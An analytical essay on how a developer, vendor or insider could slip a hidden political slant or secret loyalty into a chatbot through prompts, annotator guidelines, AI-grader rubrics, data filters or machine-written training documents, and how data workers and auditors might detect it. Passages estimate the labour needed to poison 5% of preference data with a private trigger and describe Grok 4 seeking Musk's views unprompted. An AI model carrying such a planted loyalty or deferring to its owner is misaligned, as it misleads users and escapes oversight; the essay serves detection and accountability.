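Prompt edits give a developer limited control over a model's political lean. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A developer who wanted a more consistent lean would probably have to train the model to have it.

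Grok 4, released the same month, shows that a model can defer to its owner without any such instruction. On controversial questions, it searched for Musk's opinions before answering, though its system prompt did not mention them. The programmer Simon Willison attributed this to the model having picked up that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. There may never have been a guideline behind the behavior for anyone to leak.

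Training can bypass annotators too. Snoswell explains in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that the same manual of preferred ethical positions can guide human reviewers or an AI grader. Thousands of people may read a sentence in a guideline for annotators, but if the same sentence is in an AI grader's rubric, the only people who read it might be its author, those who approve it and the engineers who run the grader.

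An AI grader may also follow the sentence more faithfully than human annotators do. In the earlier example about warmth towards a finance minister, annotators obeyed the rule 80% of the time, which gave a gap of 1.39 between the scores of warm and cool answers. If an AI grader obeyed it 98% of the time and the developer fitted a reward model to its choices, the odds would be 49 to 1 and the gap would be ln 49, or about 3.9. People sometimes forget a bad rule or refuse to apply it, which weakens its effect. Automation removes that protection as well as the potential witnesses.

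The developer's own staff are not much of a safeguard either, although behaviour documents often pass through several departments and someone might object. Reuters obtained a 200-page guide to what Meta's chatbots could say, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had all approved. It allowed romantic conversations with children, according to Marketing AI Institute. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was revising the rules.

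Curation gives a small group even more reach. According to Snoswell, OpenAI considered Wikipedia a better source than most and showed it to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, up to six times more often than other material. Apple says it filters web text for safety, profanity, spam and quality. Annotators who later compare a model's answers would have no way of knowing what a filter had removed. The engineers who maintain the filter could find out by examining the discarded text, not just measuring how much there was.

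Developers can also teach a model values by giving it documents to read. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with this on older Claude models. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behaved well each improved the models' behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas also cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not help on separate audits, so the indirect methods generalized better in these experiments.

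An AI model can write such documents in enormous numbers from a short description. Anthropic used the technique to make Claude behave better, but it could serve other purposes. A few people could commission thousands of articles and stories in which admirable characters all trust a certain company, without any contractor having to mark one answer as better than another.

### How much people still do

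AI companies still use human data workers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox saw. Anthropic also confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. But the number of workers doesn't show what share of the training signal they provide. Ten thousand contractors who each grade 50 answers a day produce 500,000 grades, which could be a small fraction of what an automated grader produces in the same time.

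The work has also changed. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile of the vendor for investors, describes a business that once centred on written examples and comparisons. Experts at Surge also write rubrics and automatic checks, and since 2024 demand has moved towards simulated environments in which AI agents practise whole tasks. People doing this work make fewer judgements, but each one has more influence. A lawyer who writes a rubric for contract reviews would presumably notice a requirement to favour one company's contracts, but would not know what other criteria the developer added later.

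Some of the data that developers pay people to produce comes from AI. Cox found that multiple contractors on OpenAI's projects lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors who spoke to Cox, said that its contracts strictly prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, suspiciously fast work and certain punctuation habits. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which OpenAI's project documents describe as unreliable, or to tell a suspected contractor what raised the suspicion.

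Nobody knows how many contractors paste their tasks into a chatbot undetected, so a figure for "human" data in 2026 would be uncertain even if developers published one. This cheating weakens oversight because contractors who do it have probably not thought much about the guideline, and the headcount therefore overstates how many people might notice something odd in it.

### What a plotter would need a workforce for

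Misuse has to involve the workforce when it depends on shifting many human judgements in the same direction. A developer that still relies on people to rate answers cannot get a consistent political lean, or consistent tact about its own products, without telling the raters what to prefer. xAI's tutor documents are the clearest example of such an instruction. Raters need to know the rule but not the reason for it, so a leaked instruction may be a bland sentence about sensitive topics.

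A vendor or an outsider who tampered with a guideline would also have to involve the workers. Annotators might then be the only people able to notice, because the developer might not know the instruction existed, as Anthropic says happened with Surge's list of websites. Workers would do the most good here if they could ask the developer directly whether a rule was genuine.

Someone planting a secret loyalty that depends on a private trigger would want to avoid using annotators, because explaining the trigger to thousands of contractors would risk exposing it. A small team could write the training examples or have a model write them. Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference comparisons and the team wants to replace 5% of them, the share of prompts that Bhalla and colleagues altered to teach their models new traits. At five minutes each, 5,000 comparisons would take about 417 hours, or roughly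 two weeks for five people working full time. An AI model could write them in an afternoon. These figures are illustrative, and a loyalty that had to survive further training and testing might need much more data and skill. Still, labour no longer seems to be much of an obstacle, which leaves access to the training data as the main one.

Prompt edits need the fewest people, but they are also the easiest to undo and, if the developer publishes its prompts, the easiest to discover. Filters, rubrics for AI graders and machine-written documents are more worrying because they involve few insiders and have lasting effects on the model. The people who could catch this misuse are mainly curation staff, the engineers who run training and whoever approves the rubrics. That might be a few dozen people at a large developer and a handful at a small one.

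Annotators may still see the results. Contractors on a project like Lily read many replies, and if a hidden filter had made ChatGPT unusually favourable to the finance minister, some of them would probably notice. They would have only the model's behaviour to go on, with no written instruction to show a manager or a journalist, and would have to decide whether a handful of favourable answers meant anything. If only a rare phrase triggered the loyalty, they would most likely never see it.

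## What a single worker is allowed to see

To judge a suspicious instruction, an annotator needs to know who ordered the work, what the data is for, what else the guideline contains and where the model will end up. AI companies spread these facts across several layers of employer. Security services call this compartmentalization, the practice of dividing work and information so that each person knows only what their task requires. In data work it seems to have grown mostly out of outsourcing and commercial secrecy, but it would be just as useful to someone misusing training.

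### From developer to freelancer

The developer's project staff know the most. They choose the data, write or commission the guideline and know which model they are training, but they may know little about the people who do the work. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the news site Rest of World that people he interviews at big companies sometimes don't know how many such workers they have, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic's statement that it had never heard of Surge's list of approved websites is consistent with this.

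A vendor's account managers deal with the client, so they know its name, but they know only as much about the purpose of the work as the client chooses to tell them. Sometimes another company is between the vendor and the worker. One US lawsuit over the dismissal of more than 500 workers names Scale AI, its platform Outlier and a staffing firm, HireArt. A firm that only recruits and pays people has little reason to read the guideline.

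Freelancers usually know the least. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 from Outlier and its competitors. Outlier gives clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun, and most of its workers don't know who the clients are. "It's strictly forbidden to discuss our suspicions," a language specialist there told the reporters.

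The table shows roughly who knows what on an outsourced project, though arrangements vary a good deal.

| Layer | Client's name | Purpose of the data | Guideline | Final use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's project staff | Yes | Yes | All of it, apart from anything the vendor adds | Usually |
| Vendor's account managers | Yes | What the client tells them | The client's version and the vendor's additions | In outline |
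| Subcontractor or staffing firm | Sometimes | Little | Only if it also manages the work | Seldom |
| Freelancer | Often a code name | A sentence or two | The part for the current task | Seldom |

None of these columns shows who approved a rule. Even a vendor's account manager would normally have to take the client's word for that.

An annotator can sometimes identify a client from the content of a rule, even when the project has a code name. An annotator could reasonably guess the client from Apple's guideline, which had a category headed "Apple Brand Impacts". Any rule that favours a particular actor has to identify that actor somehow, so the annotator will often know who benefits, but it's harder to know who asked for the rule. A rule that favours a finance minister could come from the minister's office, from a developer hoping for a tax break, or from a vendor employee with strong opinions.

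Outsiders can't easily find out which AI companies a vendor supplies. For *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, Silva searched media reports, union statements and company publications for firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. She found at least 30. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The real numbers are probably higher, since the search could find only publicly disclosed relationships, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. A journalist who obtains a guideline from one of these vendors may therefore be unable to tell whose model it shaped, as happened with the safety rules that Surge AI left online.

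A developer that uses several vendors can also hide a bias in how it divides tasks among them. Suppose it asks one vendor's annotators to prefer the warmer of two answers about public figures, and sends them tasks about the finance minister but none about the minister's rivals. A second vendor's annotators get the rivals, with an instruction to prefer answers that mention criticisms. Either rule could appear in an honest guideline. The reward model learns from both sets of comparisons, so it gives higher scores to warmth about the minister and criticism of the rivals, even though no annotator has done anything odd. Only someone who sees both batches, probably an engineer or a member of the curation staff, could notice. There is no public example of this, but it would take little more than control over which tasks go to which vendor.

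### Project Maven

The best-documented case of annotators working on a project they knew nothing about is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to help air force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. The Pentagon had quietly brought in Google to develop the AI. The system needed images in which people had marked buildings, trees and other objects before it could learn to tell them apart. The Intercept reported on the annotators' part in the programme in February 2019.

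In October 2017 Google sent a set of images from wide-area motion imagery to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, along with labelling instructions. Over the next month, engineers improved the guidelines as the results came in. Leaked documents described the eventual goal as a system that would let an official click on a building and see everything associated with it, including people and vehicles.

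Figure Eight broke this kind of work into small tasks for people who signed up online, many of them in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States. Will Pleskow, an account executive at the company, confirmed that the people who labelled the images did not know they were working for Google or for the military. Clients could identify themselves, he said, but "most of the time, it's kept anonymous". A former worker on the platform said that people were usually told the purpose of a task, such as helping machines to recognise a certain product, but not which company would receive the data. Another remembered learning who the client was in only a handful of cases, typically academic studies.

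Google's own employees did find out, and several resigned in protest. Others demanded that the company give up warfare technology altogether. Even they were not told everything. Executives put the contract's value at $9 million, while internal documents showed that Google expected the project to grow to $250 million. Google then announced that it would not renew its work on Maven after the first phase, though it did not rule out other military work.

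Information alone may not explain why the informed Google engineers protested and the uninformed crowdworkers didn't, because the groups differed in many other ways. The engineers had high salaries, colleagues nearby and an employer that wanted to keep them. People on crowdwork sites could earn as little as $1 an hour and mostly never met. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers after Maven became public, but this is weak evidence that they didn't mind, because someone who had drawn boxes around buildings in 2017 had no easy way of knowing whether those boxes had gone to the Pentagon.

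Journalists have since reported similar arrangements. In February 2026, an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, published by the Pulitzer Center, revealed that the vendor Appen had worked for Big Safari, a secretive US military unit that installs technology in surveillance planes. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Done Data Work?* that many of the people who unknowingly did military work through Appen were in Kenya. In 2023, the bureau had found that another platform, Toloka, was helping to develop facial recognition software that the Russian government uses to track protests and arrest protesters. Five African freelancers who had worked for Toloka told The Continent that they had not known what their work was for, and some were shocked to learn.

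These cases show that a vendor can keep a project's purpose from its workers, even one that many of them would object to. They are less useful as a guide to whether a vendor could hide a political slant in a chatbot. Workers who draw boxes around trees can't tell from the task who wants the trees labeled, but workers who apply an instruction about political answers have to see that instruction.

### Ordinary reasons for secrecy

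Most practices that withhold information from annotators have a business purpose, so their presence is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

Code names hide a developer's identity from freelancers, which helps protect its plans from competitors. The list of tasks a company is paying for shows roughly what its next model will be able to do, and a large vendor may work for several rivals at once. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google quickly cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy and data. Silva cites estimates that Google had been worth $150 million to Scale, about a fifth of its income.

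Dividing the work into small tasks lets thousands of people work at once and makes it easier to pay them by the piece and compare their answers. It can also leave them almost no time to think. The journalist Dias (2026) found in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that people in Brazil checking facts in posts and advertisements for Meta, through Appen, had to assess 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, for about 10 cents each. Some of the posts concerned politics, and under this pressure workers often asked ChatGPT to classify them.

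Developers change guidelines because models improve, annotators run into cases that nobody foresaw, and the first draft of almost any instruction is ambiguous. Maven's engineers rewrote their guidelines within weeks. But constant updates make a strange new line harder for an annotator to notice, because there is no stable version to compare it with. Someone who joins a project in June also has no reason to know what the guideline contained in March. Politico could describe Apple's changes only because it had both versions.

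Companies can also remove people from projects abruptly, because of fraud or poor work or because clients no longer need data. Outlier's terms of service do not promise work. The company suspended the account of a worker in India after about three days of comparing AI answers, for an unspecified breach of policy, and did not properly respond to questions. AFP (2025) reported that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, suddenly cut off data workers in Kenya in March 2024, allegedly without paying what it owed them. Scale acknowledged only that it had reduced its presence there.

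A suspended worker will usually lose access to the guideline, the task history and the project's chat channel at the same time. Anyone who begins to have doubts a month later must rely on memory, unless they broke the rules by keeping a copy. Former employees can have trouble recovering even their own records. Of three former workers at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Kenya, two could no longer log in to see their payslips, and the third could view them but not download them.

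### Confidentiality and dependence

Confidentiality agreements have the most obvious justification. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read what real people type into ChatGPT, and those people would not want reviewers to discuss it. Amazon checks whether a vendor's employees sign non-disclosure agreements before recommending the vendor to its cloud customers, but Silva found no sign that it checks their working conditions.

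The confidentiality agreements often cover much more than users' privacy. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* describes how five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used European data protection law to request their own employment papers from Teleperformance and Sama. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Four received a contract or appointment letter, and the two who had worked for Sama also received the confidentiality agreements they had signed, which the company had never given them before.

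Sama's agreements covered any information about the company's operations and stayed in force for five years after the worker left. They also entitled the company to seek a court order against a worker, not just money. One of the two workers at first received a copy missing the page with clauses 4 to 11 of 17, which included the five-year term and the provision on court orders.

The contracts gave little idea of what the job was. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "customer service representative grade 1A", and a Sama document on the scope of the work did not contain the words "content moderation". Five moderators at two companies can't represent the industry, but the companies' own documents are better evidence than anyone's memory of what they signed.

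Attempts to interview data workers suggest how much these agreements deter them from speaking. When the labour rights organisation Equidem approached data labellers and content moderators about their working conditions, 75 of 105 in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined to talk, according to *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025). Bhattacharjee is Equidem's head of research. A labeller who did speak said he could not tell even his family about his work. Another data worker, who told AFP that one employer had failed to pay her about $900, couldn't name her former employer because of an agreement she had signed.

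Equidem's figures need some care, because the claim that confidentiality agreements frightened people into refusing interviews came from organisers and union leaders, not from those who refused. Plenty of people turn down interviews with strangers because they are busy or see no benefit. Still, 72 of the 215 agreed to talk. If anything like a third of a large workforce would discuss its conditions with a researcher, a company would struggle to keep a guideline secret for long, though handing over a confidential document is much riskier than describing one's hours. An agreement may also scare someone out of reporting wrongdoing even if it could not lawfully stop them.

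Financial dependence probably adds to the fear. In the Communications Workers of America survey of 160 people, which the Alphabet Workers Union carried out with the advocacy group TechEquity, 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for that time. 23% had health insurance through their employer.

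The survey also bears on how well these workers could judge an instruction. Some 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, so a confusing rule would not be unusual. But 74% were concerned about AI spreading disinformation, and 47% about its use to suppress free speech. These percentages could be too high, because a union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad and dissatisfied workers may have been keener to take part. Even so, a large minority worries about censorship, and these workers might not ignore a rule protecting a politician. They mostly lack the facts to connect that worry to the task in front of them.

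### Monitoring

Vendors who pay by the hour need to know that freelancers are working, and vendors who pay by the task need to know that a human did the work. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier used Hubstaff, a program with an on-screen timer that workers had to pause even to go to the toilet. In October 2026, Outlier's other monitoring led to a legal dispute in Europe.

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each is on behalf of an individual Outlier worker (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, who must pass an invasive biometric check before they can earn money. The group also alleges that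 outside trackers follow people as they work and that Scale failed to answer workers' requests for their own data.

In its French complaint, noyb alleges that a tool named Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The filings refer to as many as 19 trackers. Researchers said the records could be used to replay a work session.

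Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it disclosed its practices, obtained contributors' consent, and used its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Scale's published terms are more informative here than the disputed trackers. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, examined a notice of 19 August 2026 about a separate screen-recording tool that Outlier uses on some projects. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, which can include other tabs, notifications and personal messages. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days, but keeps any selected for an investigation. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot. Workers may refuse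 the recording, but then they can't do paid work on that project.

If a worker copied a guideline into an email to a journalist during a monitored session, the tool could easily take a screenshot of it. It would not record the worker photographing the screen with a phone, since it doesn't use the webcam. This monitoring will therefore not stop a careful person from leaking a document. It is more likely to discourage someone who is uneasy and wants to look up the client or ask a friend what a rule might mean, which is how most people would begin.

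### People who see more

Annotators on a developer's own staff at least know whose model they are training. xAI's tutors, for example, could compare the company's instructions with its owner's public promises. A freelancer on a project named Jellyfish Rubrics can't make that comparison without knowing which company the model belongs to.

Curation staff see even more. A manager who chooses data sources may know why the company dropped one, what a filter removed, and who asked for these changes. That could be enough to tell an approved policy from a private favour.

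Curation staff who leak are easier to trace because so few people know what they know. If a newspaper publishes a document that only 12 people can open, the company can question all of them by the end of the day. If 5,000 people could open it, the company would have to rely on access logs and might not find the source. Workers who know more therefore tend to be easier to identify. A freelancer can leak a rule fairly safely but can't explain it, while a manager who could explain it would be an obvious suspect.

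A company could narrow that gap by giving each reader a slightly different copy. A document with n places where the wording can take either of two forms has 2ⁿ possible versions. Four places are enough to give each of 12 managers a unique copy, and 13 are enough for 5,000 annotators, since 2¹³ is 8,192. If a newspaper then printed the text word for word, the company could identify whose copy it came from. Guidelines that thousands of people must apply consistently are awkward to vary, but small differences in punctuation or spelling would work.

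### Pooling what workers know

Despite this secrecy, guidelines keep leaking, as they did from xAI, Apple's contractor and Project Lily. Clients' names also become public. AlgorithmWatch obtained an internal document that listed Google as an Outlier client, and a California court case mentioned Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company. Dias learned about Appen's projects by contacting workers directly and joining the online groups where they help each other with tasks.

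This kind of secrecy works much better on individuals than on groups. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an early crowdwork platform, built their own ways to share information. *CrowdWorkSheets* lists several outside forums and Turkopticon, a browser add-on for reviewing clients. These tools mostly help workers avoid bad payers, but workers could also use them to ask whether anyone else had received a strange instruction.

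Pooling matters even more when a slant shows only in the model's answers. Suppose an annotator sees one reply about the finance minister each working day, and a neutral model's replies would be favourable half the time. With that model, all five replies in a week would be favourable about once in 32 weeks. With a slanted model whose replies are favourable 80% of the time, this would still happen in only about one week in three, so one person's week is poor evidence either way. A hundred annotators who combined their notes for the week would have 500 replies. About 250 would be favourable if the model were neutral and about 400 if it were slanted, a difference too large to put down to chance.

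Workers would have to find each other to compare their instructions, and vendors discourage that. Appen's terms tell workers not to discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside its own channels, and Outlier forbids its workers even to share their guesses about the client. A company protecting a product launch would want such rules, but they also prohibit the comparisons that could expose a slant.

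## Whether misuse can be told from ordinary guidance

An annotator who finds a strange rule, and perhaps learns that others were given it too, still has to decide whether it is misuse. A guideline mainly shows what annotators should prefer. It may also show who benefits, but it seldom shows why anyone wanted the rule or who else knows about it.

### Four tests

A worker could turn the definition of misuse into four questions about an instruction:

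1. Does it favour a named actor?
2. Does it contradict the developer's published behaviour document?
3. Is someone hiding it from people who should know?
4. Did it skip the normal approval?

A rule is misuse only if it favours someone in particular and is either secret or missing an approval. A rule that favours nobody in particular may be foolish or unfair, but it isn't misuse. The definition doesn't require the rule to contradict the behaviour document, but a contradiction is a useful clue, because a company that didn't mind people knowing about the rule could have changed the document to match.

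Anyone with the guideline can check whether it names a particular person or group, but a name proves little by itself, since a rule about a politician may exist to prevent libel. It helps to replace the name with a rival's and see whether the rule still sounds reasonable. Under a similar standard in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should give the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The swap doesn't work when the facts differ. If only the finance minister is on trial for fraud, a rule about describing the trial has no counterpart for a rival. Someone planning misuse can also leave the name out. The rule "Treat official forecasts as more reliable than critics' forecasts" would help the minister but look like ordinary advice about sources.

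A contractor can check a rule against the developer's behaviour document only if the developer has published one and the contractor knows who the developer is, which code names often prevent. When both conditions are met, the comparison can be quite precise. In the October 2025 version of its document, OpenAI said the model should not have earning revenue for OpenAI as a goal. It also forbade the model to pursue an agenda of its own by concealing relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints selectively or refusing to discuss controversial topics. A guideline that told ChatGPT's annotators to prefer answers that don't criticise the minister would be hard to reconcile with that.

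Anthropic's annotators could cite a similar text. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes a passage from the constitution saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A rule that rewarded such help would directly contradict that passage.

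OpenAI says that its public document, though incomplete, is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave, so a guideline that contradicts it needs an explanation. The explanation may be mundane. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour between the present and three months ahead, so a guideline can lag behind it. The document also keeps changing, most recently on 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI also admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour inconsistent with the document, which it treats as a serious bug.

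An annotator can infer very little from a guideline being confidential, because nearly all guidelines are. Companies also have good reasons to keep particular rules private. OpenAI points out that a detailed policy on dangerous information may itself contain that information. To judge whether a rule is being hidden from people who should know about it, a worker would need to know what the company has told its users, auditors, directors and regulators. Contractors don't see those conversations, and employees may not either. Even a manager who chooses training data could easily be unaware of what the auditors saw.

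To check whether a rule was approved, staff need a record of who wrote it, who reviewed it and when, and the company's policy on who must sign off. Some employees can look these up, but a contractor can only ask the vendor, which may not know.

| Test | Can a contractor check it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a named actor | Usually, if the rule gives the name | The tasks and rules that other workers and vendors received |
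| Contradicts the behaviour document | Yes, if the developer is known and has published one | The version in force and the purpose of the data |
| Hidden from people who should know | Hardly ever | What the company told users, auditors, directors and regulators |
| Skipped approval | No | The change record and the company's approval policy |

A contractor can show that a rule favours someone and conflicts with a public promise. That is a good reason to ask about the rule, but it doesn't establish misuse.

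Even an insider with the change record can be misled if the person who benefits from a change also approves it. Checking for approval would have exposed both unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt in 2025, because each bypassed xAI's normal review. But it would not expose a chief executive who puts a self-serving rule through the usual process. The approval record would look normal, and the misuse would lie in hiding the rule from the board, a regulator or the public.

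### Hard cases

A developer might announce that its chatbot will be conservative, or socialist, and write guidelines to match. Such rules favour an outlook rather than a particular actor, and anyone can read about them. Kwon and colleagues suggest in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as directives in a published model spec. That seems reasonable, since users who dislike the slant can choose another chatbot. xAI's instructions to its tutors were close to this case because Musk had announced their general direction.

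Declaring one slant does not justify a hidden one, though. If a company promised a chatbot free of political correctness but quietly told annotators to go easy on its owner's other businesses, workers used to the declared slant might not question the hidden one.

The same slant can be acceptable in one product and break a company's promise in another. OpenAI lets business customers set the model's point of view. In one of its examples, a customer has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that anyone chose this stance. But OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT. An annotator who sees a conversation without knowing which product it came from can't tell which standard applies.

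Rules that protect the company's own brand always favour a named actor, and many are harmless. In an example from OpenAI's document, the assistant for a store called Acme properly steers customers towards Acme's products and doesn't bring up competitors. People expect something different when they ask a general assistant for advice. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free version of ChatGPT, the model should mention that the free plan may be enough. It should also write a critique of OpenAI on request. An annotator told to mark down criticism of OpenAI would therefore have found a clear contradiction. Apple's instruction to treat its brand as a sensitive topic would be harder to judge.

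A rule that a government requires can heavily favour that government and still not be misuse as defined here. China's requirements for AI services, for example, are public, and the state has approved them. Many people would consider political censorship worse than a secret favour for a finance minister. The tests are consistent with that view, because they detect hidden or unapproved favours and don't measure harm.

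OpenAI's document treats a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as a violation. It makes an exception for local legal requirements, but commits the company to being open about any significant changes they cause in ChatGPT's behaviour, especially changes that could affect fundamental rights. An annotator told to prefer evasive answers for one country's users could check whether OpenAI had announced such a change.

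A government might also order a change and forbid the company to disclose it. The change would then be legal and approved, but hidden. Whether it was misuse would depend on whether users were entitled to know about it, which the government is trying to settle by ordering secrecy. Someone who thinks people have a right to know when a state is shaping their information, whatever its laws say, would call it misuse, but someone who thinks national law defines what users are entitled to know would not.

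A legitimate rule can look more suspicious than one meant to misuse the model. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model describes the finance minister more harshly than rivals with similar records. To correct this, the developer asks annotators to compare pairs of answers about the minister and prefer the warmer one. The people who ran the tests know that the rule serves neutrality, but the annotators see only an unexplained rule that favours a named politician and seems to contradict the developer's promise of neutrality. Or the developer might ask annotators to write flattering answers as examples for a filter that recognises propaganda, so that the model can avoid such answers. A sentence of explanation would reassure the annotators in either case, but someone trying to misuse the model could give the same explanation.

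### False alarms and partisan workers

Most strange rules are innocent, so even careful workers who report them will usually be wrong. As an invented example, suppose that one value-shaping instruction in a thousand is misuse, and that workers flag 90% of the bad instructions and 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 100,000 instructions, they would flag 90 bad ones and 4,995 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of their reports would be right. Any test for something rare has this problem, and a company that receives 55 baseless reports for every good one may stop reading them. If workers first checked the behaviour document and asked for the reason behind the rule, they might flag only 0.5% of the innocent instructions. About 15% of their reports would then be right, provided these checks didn't also lead them to dismiss real misuse.

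Misuse is harder to tell from ordinary guidance when the topic is political. A worker who feels strongly about abortion or immigration may think that an instruction to present both sides favours the wrong one. OpenAI concedes that its preference for objectivity may be controversial, because the model may stay neutral on topics that some people consider morally wrong. It says the model should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong and that the Earth isn't flat, but should generally take no stance on euthanasia. A partisan could dispute where that line falls, and wherever a developer draws it, somebody will believe that a question on the neutral side has an obvious answer.

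The tests filter out some of these complaints. For example, the instruction "Present both sides on immigration" names no actor and matches the published document. A partisan can reply that neutrality still helps one party, and may be right, because almost any rule about disputed policy helps somebody. If workers treat every rule that helps a party as favouring a named actor, they will report many ordinary rules. Counting only rules that single the party out avoids this, but misses any rule deliberately worded to help the party without naming it. The narrow reading seems better for contractors, who can't investigate further, while an insider who can find out how the rule came to be written has more reason to consider its effects.

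Partisanship also hides misuse, because workers who agree with a slant are likely to find it sensible and have little reason to mention it. xAI's tutors, for example, disagreed about whether Grok's training favoured the right. Swapping the names in a rule helps here too, because it makes a worker consider whether the rule would be acceptable if it protected the other side. A politically mixed workforce is more likely to include someone who notices a slant, but it will also produce more false alarms from all sides.

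### How many comparisons it takes

An annotator who hasn't seen any rule might still suspect a slant from the labels. Suppose each comparison about a finance minister has a warm answer and a cool one, and each would win half the time in neutral data. If the warm answer wins 80% of the time, about 20 comparisons are enough to notice. Someone slanting the data on purpose might settle for 55%, which would take far more comparisons to notice.

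Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of finding a slant in neutral data and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of comparisons needed, n, is then

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the slant roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, because the size of the slant is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared. A 60/40 slant requires about 190 comparisons.

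An annotator who judges one comparison about the minister each working day would need about three years to reach 780, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. Five thousand annotators working at the same rate would together reach that number in a little over an hour. A single annotator also mostly sees their own choices, so the count would measure that person's taste or obedience rather than the slant in the dataset. A reviewer who checks other people's labels is better placed, but may still see only a few on any one politician.

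A slant this small can have a large effect. In the reward model formula, a 55/45 split gives a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, between the scores of warm and cool answers. If the chatbot originally gave both kinds equally often and the penalty strength β were 0.1, training would make it give the warm answer 88% of the time. The slant would then be easier to see in the finished model than in the labels that caused it.

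Neutral data might not split evenly either. The minister may have had a good year, or annotators may prefer warm answers about anyone. Comparing the minister with a rival deals with this, but then both percentages are uncertain. Distinguishing 55% for one from 50% for the other takes about 1,560 comparisons on each, or more than 3,000 in total.

False alarms also increase as more annotators search for slants. If 5,000 annotators each collected enough comparisons from neutral data and tested them at the 5% significance threshold, about 250 would find a slant that wasn't there. These annotators would sincerely believe their results and could show a journalist the calculations behind them.

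### What the whole dataset can reveal

Curation staff and auditors who have all the comparisons can count them and look for rules that nobody has shown them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring written principles from annotators' choices. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the comparisons, and the method keeps the rules that best reproduce the annotators' choices.

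To test the method, the researchers built 30 comparisons from three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The recovered rules often matched these preferences closely. The researchers also took real comparisons and reversed the annotators' choices. A language model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices without the recovered rules and 61% when it followed them. The method can therefore pick up preferences that conflict with a model's own, though a short list of rules leaves many choices unexplained.

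Ordinary research data can also be slanted. When one answer put neutrality ahead of providing information, annotators in a dataset called PRISM chose it 58% of the time, while users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena chose it about 41% of the time. Anyone expecting a 50/50 split could mistake either figure for evidence of deliberate manipulation.

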